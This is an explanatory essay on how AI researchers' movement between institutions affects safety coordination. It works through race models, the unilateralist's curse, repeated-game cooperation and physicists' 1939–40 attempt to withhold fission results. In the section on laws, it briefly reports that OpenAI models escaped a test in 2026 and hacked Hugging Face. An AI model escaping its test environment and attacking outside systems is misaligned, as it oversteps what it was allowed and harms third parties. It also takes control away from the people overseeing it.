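# How the spread of AI researchers across companies, universities, defence bodies and national programmes affects safety coordination

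## Where AI researchers work and what safety coordination requires

Researchers who can build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work in several kinds of institution. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models. Universities educate most of the field's researchers and still publish much of its science. Armed forces run laboratories and buy AI systems, while governments fund national programmes and testing institutes. A few independent organisations, such as the Californian non-profit METR, test models built by others. Dispersal is the spread of AI researchers and their knowledge across these institutions.

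The spread of AI researchers across organisations matters to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour. Most precautions have some drawback for the developer that takes them. A company that spends two extra months testing a model, for example, gives its rivals two months to gain ground, so each developer would like the others to be careful but may be tempted to take less care itself. Whether rivals can agree on shared precautions and keep to them depends partly on who employs the researchers, what those employers let them say, and where they go when they leave.

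### The institutions

Frontier companies, which train some of the most capable AI models of the day, have most of the money and computing power. Companies produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026). In 2021 Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US federal government gave to all non-defence academic research on AI.

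National programmes are easy to confuse with government institutes. A national programme, such as the US Genesis Mission or Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, pools public money and computing power for research goals that a government sets. A government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, mainly tests and studies companies' models.

| Institution | Who pays | What earns promotion | What staff may publish | Who can order a change of course |
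| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Investors, customers | Better models and products | What managers clear | Chief executive, board |
| University | Governments, foundations, students, some companies | Papers, citations, grants | Nearly everything, unless a sponsor's contract forbids it | No single person |
| Defence body | Defence ministry | Meeting a military need | What passes security review | Commanders, ministers |
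| National programme | Taxpayers, often with company partners | Meeting the programme's goals | Most academic work, less where security is at stake | Sponsoring ministry or agency |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Tests and advice that officials use | Findings, minus company secrets and security risks | Ministers |
| Independent evaluator | Donors, some clients | A name for sound testing | Findings, within the terms of access to a model | Its own board, though a developer can end access |

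The rows are rough, and a professor with a part-time company post belongs in two of them. But the differences between rows do make it harder for universities and companies to work together. Academics need to publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, because their careers and grants depend on it, while a company that supplies private data needs to control the trained model, which encodes patterns from that data. *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (2026) traces failed collaborations to this clash of incentives rather than to disagreement about science. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cite evidence that researchers accept company jobs that let them publish at salaries about 20 per cent below those of comparable jobs that don't.

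The last column probably matters most for coordination. A chief executive can commit a whole company to a precaution in an afternoon and drop it just as quickly. Universities divide control among allocation committees, advisory boards and peer reviewers, so nobody there can sign an agreement on behalf of all the researchers or order them all to abandon a practice they believe in.

### How knowledge travels

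Papers and code contain only part of what a researcher knows. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when the people who have it move.

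For a classic study begun in 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new high-pressure gas laser invented at a Canadian defence laboratory. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories with working lasers had learned from visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. Collins later gave an example of what a visit could teach in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser worked only if the wire between the heavy capacitor and the electrode was short. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, but someone who had seen a working model would build a frame to hold the capacitor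 close to the electrode.

People can learn by trial and error instead of from a teacher, but it takes time. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iran's uranium centrifuges kept destroying themselves, although the engineers had plenty of information about how to make them. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat unbalanced the spinning machines. The programme probably took weeks to work out that assemblers needed fabric gloves.

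Software can be copied perfectly and lasers cannot, so the comparison with AI is loose. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, nevertheless call frontier AI knowledge "highly tacit and fast-moving". They assume this and measure a likely consequence. They traced about 22,000 students and junior colleagues of some 2,000 leading AI scientists into American jobs, and found productivity gains of 8 to 13 per cent at the firms that hired them. Firms able to attract such people may be unusual in other ways. Baviskar and colleagues also suggest that these recruits bring norms and contacts with them, which would matter a good deal for safety, but productivity figures cannot show whether they do.

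Knowledge about AI spreads through three channels: publication, movement of staff and formal sharing agreements.

Publication reaches everyone, including rivals, but it has become patchier. The share of papers with company funding has fallen by 14 per cent since 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), perhaps because large companies now prefer their own outlets. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* documents that researchers publish less after moving to top technology firms. Some firms also release a model's code and weights (the numbers that training produces) while withholding the training data, so outsiders can run the model but cannot check how it was made.

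Tacit knowledge spreads when staff change employers. Economists call this "learning by hiring", a phrase that *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) applies to AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect a particular document or design, but employees take their general skill with them. The line between confidential information and general skill is open to dispute. Axios reports in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

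*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of AI researchers as "small and dense", and Axios reports that rival companies hire from the same pool, invest in one another and rent from the same cloud providers. Former colleagues who now work at competing companies can discuss safety with each other. But their departures also break up research teams that need years together to build trust.

Formal sharing agreements let companies pass on selected information without publishing it. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary one. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards), threats from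 people trying to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This is the companies' own account. The full information-sharing agreement is not public, as an online comment headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. Universities, defence bodies and independent evaluators have no part in the exchange so far.

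### What coordination needs

A safety norm is a practice for reducing risk that institutions expect one another to follow, whether or not a law requires it. One example is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Safety coordination means that several institutions adopt such a norm, check that the others follow it, and keep to it themselves, even though each might gain by being the only one to drop it.

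Coordination has four requirements:

- a common view of the risk
- information about what the others are doing
- a way to check that information
- a cost for breaking ranks

A small game from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, helps to explain why. Two companies each choose whether to develop AI carefully or cut corners. For one of them, let *a* be the value of both taking care, *b* the value of taking care while the rival cuts corners, *c* the value of cutting corners while the rival takes care, and *d* the value of both cutting corners. If the company thinks its rival will take care with probability *p*, then care is the better choice when

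*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

In an invented example, let *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 2. Both companies prefer mutual care (3 each) to mutual carelessness (2 each). But each does better by cutting corners whatever the rival does, 4 against 3 or 2 against 0, so even complete trust does not help. Now suppose that anyone who cuts corners loses 1.5, through a fine or lost customers. Then *c* drops to 2.5 and *d* to 0.5, and care becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds one half, so reliable information about the rival can change the outcome. The penalty also depends on checks that detect cheating often enough. If cheating is discovered only half the time, the expected loss is 0.75, *c* is 3.25, and cutting corners is again the better choice at any level of trust.

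A company's view of the risk affects the values it assigns. One that expects a careless race to end in disaster for everyone, itself included, will assign a low value to *d* and perhaps to *c*. If a company thinks the danger is hype, it won't assign such low values, and its more cautious rivals will have good reason to doubt that it will take care.

The game leaves a lot out, as Askell and colleagues admit. Companies can take more or less care over safety, and can neglect it without ever deciding to. Rivals also meet repeatedly, so they can reward and punish one another, which makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single round. The game has only two players, so it doesn't show what happens as more teams join. Formal race models cover that case.

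### Promises, inspections and laws

A voluntary norm relies on promises and reputation. The parties to a verified agreement also let someone check whether they keep their promises. The state imposes a legal duty and can punish a company for breaking it, even if the company never agreed to it.

Experience in older industries gives some reason to doubt that promises alone are enough. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry organisation that inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

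California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting by frontier AI developers (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But California's law did not apply when OpenAI models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's attorney general still opened a formal investigation. In September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), a legal demand for evidence that the parties to a voluntary norm have no power to make of one another.

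The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell each other less about near misses if doing so triggers a duty to report them to the government. The Forum's members would bear these duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the warning is plausible because a company that fears a penalty has a reason to keep quiet.

### Two ways for a laboratory to close

A laboratory "closing" may mean that it withholds research or that it shuts down. An institution withholds research when it decides not to publish or share it, for commercial, security or safety reasons, while the work continues. The Canadian laboratory in Collins's study first ran its laser early in 1968 but, under military secrecy, did not announce it until 1970. OpenAI cited safety and security in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages instead of all at once.

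When an institute or team shuts down, its experts take their tacit knowledge to another employer or let it lapse, whereas a laboratory that withholds its work keeps its experts together and their skills in use. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if all nuclear weapons design stopped and designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because a later generation would have to rediscover much of the craft.

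That argument assumes that the work stops everywhere, but people can move if other employers remain. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded programmes to keep jobless weapons scientists from selling their expertise to hostile states. Carrigan writes that the feared exodus never happened, but many of the scientists emigrated to the West. AI researchers have many more places to go, so when one AI team closes, its knowledge is more likely to spread to other employers than to be lost.

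### Two ways to describe advanced AI

In the safety framing, advanced AI is mainly a hazard that all developers share an interest in reducing. For example, OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the advantage framing, advanced AI is mainly a way to gain a commercial, military or national lead over rivals. The White House, for example, titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

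Framing can change behaviour. In the two-company game, a company that cares mostly about being ahead puts a higher value on *c*, the reward for cutting corners while the other company takes care. Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly adversarial talk about AI can become self-fulfilling, because each side's distrust increases the other's.

One institution can use both framings. OpenAI, which made the 2018 promise, also competes hard for customers and researchers. It opposed California's safety law, SB 53, and then asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company's motive is unclear from the reversal alone, since a rule that binds every rival can serve both safety and commercial advantage.

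Researchers who change employers may bring a shared view of the risk and news of what their old colleagues are doing. They also bring know-how that helps a new employer catch up, and a company that holds back for safety reasons may lose staff to one that does not. Dispersal may therefore help meet some of the four requirements and make others harder to meet.

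## What simple models predict when more teams compete

The two-company game cannot show how adding more teams affects safety. Three other models can help, though none includes individual researchers. In these models, researchers who change employers matter only if they alter quantities such as the number of capable teams, the distance between them, or the time it takes to discover a breach.

### A race to be first

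Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. They use five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, its skill at building AI. Each team's *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ* (mu), with every value in that range equally likely.
- *µ* measures how much skill matters. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by skipping precautions compared with being good at the work.
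- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, the loss a team feels when a rival builds a safe AI first.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower skill by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team therefore values a rival's safe win as much as its own when *e* = 0, and finds it as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

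Suppose that every team can see every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

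*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least *e*. More safety could let the runner-up overtake, and less would add danger without making the leader more likely to win. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the top two. If capabilities run from 0 to 1, the average gap is 1/(*n* + 1). With *e* = 0.5, a leader with that average gap chooses safety of 0.67 when there are two teams, 0.33 when there are five and 0.18 when there are ten. Average safety over all possible gaps is a little lower for two teams, 0.58, because safety is capped at 1 and large leads therefore cannot fully offset close races. The chance of disaster is then 42 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. Risk in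 this model clearly rises with the number of teams, but the figures are not forecasts because nobody can measure capability or enmity on such scales.

If some of the leader's researchers move to the runner-up, their know-how narrows the gap. With a gap of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the new hires halve the gap to 0.1, safety drops to 0.2, and it returns to 0.4 only if enmity also halves, to 0.25. In general, the move makes the race more dangerous unless enmity falls by at least the same proportion as the gap.

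Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Friendships between former colleagues might also help, but it's hard to see how anyone would check whether they help enough. When researchers move from the runner-up to the leader, they widen the gap between the two teams and make the race safer. Researchers who leave to found a new company increase *n*, the number of teams.

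### What the teams know about each other

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. The second case sounds odd, but they think it close to the real situation in AI research, where organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. With *e* = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

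| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *µ* = 1, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, ten teams | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| *µ* = 5, two teams | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| *µ* = 5, five teams | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| *µ* = 5, ten teams | 0% | 17% | 38% |

Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case. Which of the other two columns is more dangerous depends on how much skill matters. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when *µ* is high. When all teams can see each other's capability, the runner-up only has to be close behind for the winner to be reckless, which is much more common.

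The table also shows when extra teams do no harm. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so the race stays perfectly safe until *n* exceeds *µ*/*e*. If teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two once *µ* is above about 3.8, because at least one is likely to be strong enough to win carefully. At *µ* = 5, however, the risk rises again with ten teams. Each additional team always raises the risk only when all teams know each other's capabilities.

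Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of what their old laboratory can do, which shifts the race from the middle column towards the right-hand one. That is bad for safety if skill matters a lot, but it may help slightly if cutting corners matters more.

Later work with different assumptions also finds that splitting up the field favours speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards going faster. However, Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead rather than a race to a single finishing line, and that companies that enter a market late sometimes do better because they can learn from the front-runner's research. If being first is worth little, teams have much less reason to skimp on safety.

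### When one release is enough

Harm can occur even if nobody is racing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning actors, any one of whom could do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each actor judges independently whether publishing would do more good than harm, and each is sometimes wrong. Because it takes only one actor to publish, the most optimistic one decides the outcome for everybody.

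Let *p* be the probability that one actor mistakes a harmful release for a safe one. An actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that somebody releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05, the chance of a harmful release rises from 5 per cent for a single actor to 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty, even though no actor has become more careless or selfish.

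Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the Progressive magazine worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Staff movement between companies raises *n*. If ten people at one company know a dangerous technique, that company's management decides whether to release it. If some of them then take jobs at four other companies, five management teams can each make that decision.

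But staff movement also makes institutions' judgements less independent, which the formula doesn't account for. If twenty institutions always reached the same verdict, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 5 per cent. If they formed four independent groups whose members always agreed, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Researchers who trained together and move among the same few employers may well think alike, so the formula probably overstates the danger from laboratories that share staff.

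Consultation can reduce the risk further. Suppose five actors vote and all respect the majority decision. A harmful release now needs at least three mistaken votes. If each actor errs independently 5 per cent of the time, that happens in roughly one case in a thousand, compared with 23 per cent when each acts alone. But voting helps less when actors think alike. Five actors with the same blind spot will vote for the harmful release 5 per cent of the time, no better than one actor deciding for everybody. Voting can still work when errors are mildly correlated, according to research cited in a note in *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper.

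American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. Consultation is harder when the actors don't know who else has made the same discovery, or when telling the others about it would itself release dangerous information.

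Actors who cannot talk to each other can still protect the group by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a simple case in which the true value of an initiative and each actor's error both vary by about one unit. With two actors, each should go ahead only if the benefit looks greater than 0.54 units, and with four the threshold rises to 1. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that people wrongly think the unilateralist's curse affects every group of agents. But an actor needs to know roughly how many actors there are to set the threshold, and a laboratory may not know how many others have caught up.

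The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a joint effort. Suppose a safety norm works only if all twenty institutions adopt it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one refuses is again 64 per cent. Dispersal therefore makes both leaks and failed unanimous agreements more likely.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a discussion forum, defends unilateral action against the conclusion that lone actors should defer to the group. Bostrom and colleagues themselves worry about what that conclusion would mean for whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. One answer is to count the views of everyone affected, including the public, rather than only those able to act.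 That seems right for AI too, since the people able to release a model are mostly employees of companies that profit from models.

### When a breach comes to light late

The curse concerns a single decision, whereas companies that agree on a safety norm deal with each other repeatedly. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate, which here means keeping to the norm. In each round, a company earns *R* if both keep to the norm, *T* if it alone cheats, and *P* if both cheat, where *T* > *R* > *P*. The discount factor *δ* (lower-case delta) is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A patient company has a *δ* close to 1.

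Suppose that a breach goes unnoticed until the cheat has profited for *k* rounds, after which the other company cheats for ever in return. The first *k* rounds make up a share 1 − *δ*ᵏ of the total discounted value, and all later rounds make up the remaining *δ*ᵏ. Keeping to the norm is at least as good as cheating if

*R* ≥ (1 − *δ*ᵏ)*T* + *δ*ᵏ*P*, which rearranges to *δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

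With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half, so cooperation needs a *δ* of at least 0.50 if the rival notices a defection after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.84 after four. A company that thinks the next year will settle who dominates AI may not be that patient. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round, leaving little room for reward or retaliation.

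Economists know these thresholds from the study of price-fixing. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the same figures for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Their aim was to help regulators prevent such behaviour, but the mechanism that sustains a high price could also sustain a safety norm. They go on to show what makes it break down:

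- **More firms.** The minimum *δ* is 1 − 1/*n* when rivals notice at once, so it rises from 0.50 for two firms to 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. Each firm has a smaller share to lose and more rivals to take business from.
- **Breakthroughs.** If each period brings a 20 per cent chance that one firm makes an innovation that drives the other out, two firms need a *δ* of about 0.63. At 50 per cent, no amount of patience is enough.
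- **New entrants.** A 50 per cent chance each period that an outsider enters and undercuts everyone raises the minimum for two firms to 0.67.

All three conditions hold in AI to some degree, and researchers who leave to start companies contribute directly to the third. The analogy is imperfect because a careful company may still benefit from its own precautions after a careless competitor enters, whereas it no longer benefits from keeping its price high once a competitor undercuts it.

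Movement of staff can also help cooperation by shortening *k*. A new colleague may know, long before any outsider could find out, that a rival has quietly stopped running a test. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) analyses a related game in which players who see a breach send an alarm through a network. The longer the alarm takes to reach the farthest player, the less time remains for punishment and the harder cooperation becomes. But *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players can still cooperate despite delays if they wait long enough before responding to what they observe.

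This seems to contradict the race model, in which knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. Part of the difference is what the teams learn. A leader that learns a rival is close behind is tempted to hurry, while one that learns a rival has kept its promises has a reason to keep its own. Another difference is that a team in a single race can use what it learns only to decide how much risk to run, whereas a team that deals with its rivals repeatedly can also punish them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace when both face the same risk of disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also studies two firms choosing their speed under a shared risk, and finds that faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour slowing down. Yet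 a race remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can go.

Real breaches are also harder to recognise than the formula assumes. In one of the price-fixing models, a firm that loses its sales can't tell whether a rival undercut it or customers simply stopped buying. The best response is a price war long enough to deter cheating but not permanent, since the cause may have been bad luck. Similarly, an AI company that sees a rival release a model unusually fast can't tell whether the rival skipped tests or became quicker at them. Askell and colleagues add that when an agreement is vague, it is unclear what counts as breaking it. They recommend some forgiveness, so that one misunderstanding doesn't start a spiral of distrust. Someone who used to work at the rival might be able to explain what happened.

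Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, name five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely:

- Each company trusts the others to take care.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone takes care.
- A company that takes care alone loses little.
- A company that exploits a careful rival gains little.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody takes care.

Dispersal can strengthen the first condition, because former colleagues have some basis for judging each other's promises. It tends to weaken the fourth, because closely matched companies have more to gain by abandoning coordination. Disagreements about danger make cautious companies distrust their rivals, and researchers who bring their view of the risk to a new employer may reduce those disagreements if the employer listens.

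### What the models leave out

None of the three models includes the law. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from being first. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies pay for most of their failures.

In the race model, a legal minimum for safety would let the leader take more care without losing. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chose safety of only 0.4. If the law required every team to reach 0.6, the runner-up could go no lower, and the leader could raise its own safety to just under 0.8 and still win. The rule would have to bind every team, and Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily. They also warn that regulators may know too little about the technology to set the minimum well.

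Customers can reward care by paying more for safe products, but only if they can tell which products are safe. That is difficult for complex AI systems, and people who never bought the product may suffer much of the harm. Lawsuits also have a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

The models also treat each team as a single decision-maker. This fits universities badly, because control there is divided. It also leaves out company employees, who can object, resign or warn the public, as staff at AI companies did when they described the race problem in a joint statement in July 2026. In the race model, a team that lowers *s* by 0.1 gains 0.1 on its rivals. If that decision drives away researchers whose skill was worth 0.1 in capability, the team gains nothing. Dispersal makes resigning over safety easier, because researchers have other places to work. If they join the runner-up,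 though, they narrow the gap that allowed the leader to be careful.

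## Physicists' attempt to withhold fission research, 1939 to 1940

Physicists faced similar problems shortly before the Second World War. In January 1939 they learned that a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, could split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If this process, fission, also released new neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power an electricity plant or a bomb. A few physicists tried to stop the next results from being published. They failed in 1939 but succeeded in 1940. Many of the same people were involved both times, which makes it easier to see what changed.

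### Szilard's proposal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Two years later he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on private papers and interviews. They had some reason for doubt. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard's plans relied on a nuclear phenomenon nobody had yet observed.

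News of fission reached Szilard in New York, where he had no job. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and that the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work and take precautions.

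On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was likely to look for neutrons released by fission. Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous", particularly in the hands of certain governments, but he asked for no commitment. He said only that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and said that he was working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came for several weeks, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons.

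The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They finished writing on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued with Fermi until he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

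When Fermi heard about the French article, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had not yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. If the Americans held out, he argued, Joliot would have to join them, because otherwise they would know his results without sharing their own. In terms of the repeated game, access to unpublished work would be the reward for keeping to the norm.

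On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a definite plan to his close friend Halban. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build a fission bomb or keep the important results secret, but he went along with the plan. A team in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the Physical Review, but they still needed the French to agree.

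### Why Joliot's group published

In early April the French team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington team had seen neutrons. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless kind, released some seconds after fission, and repeated his request. Joliot cabled that he had considered the question and favoured publishing. On 7 April his team sent Nature a paper estimating three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and it appeared on 22 April. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to settle the dispute at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers were published too.

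Weart reconstructs the French team's reasons from their later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. His team also feared that others would publish first and take the credit, which could leave them without the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought power stations were much closer than bombs, which was true of the bombs physicists then imagined, made from tons of natural uranium.

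The pact also seemed weak to the French team. As far as it knew, the only backers were two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. The team doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union even if every laboratory complied.

Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April to explain the refusal. He agreed with an understanding in principle, but said that to be effective it had to cover every laboratory capable of working on the question. Taken literally, that included the German laboratories from which Szilard wanted to keep the results. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, Smyth blames the refusal on a letter that the Physical Review printed because it had been submitted before all the Americans had joined. In either version, the French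 saw an apparent breach that nobody could disprove in time.

The plan had no way to check compliance, and its only penalty was exclusion from the exchange of manuscripts. Only the French and Columbia groups were doing this experiment, and because the plan needed unanimity, one refusal was enough to end it, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The movement of researchers helped start the campaign. Smyth credits it largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists, and writes that their American-born colleagues were not used to thinking of their science as military. The refugees were alert to the danger, and Weisskopf's friendship with Halban connected them to the rival laboratory, but they lacked the standing to make others act.

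The second French article convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Weart concludes that publication set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

Withholding fission research might not have delayed other physicists for long. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that once fission was public, three physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that most nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine carefully.

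### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper concluding that there was a strong possibility of making a nuclear reactor work, but he withheld it. He also proposed a fund to compensate young physicists, who would sacrifice the most by not publishing. The US government's uranium committee left the matter to the scientists. At its April meeting an admiral suggested that they censor themselves as they felt necessary.

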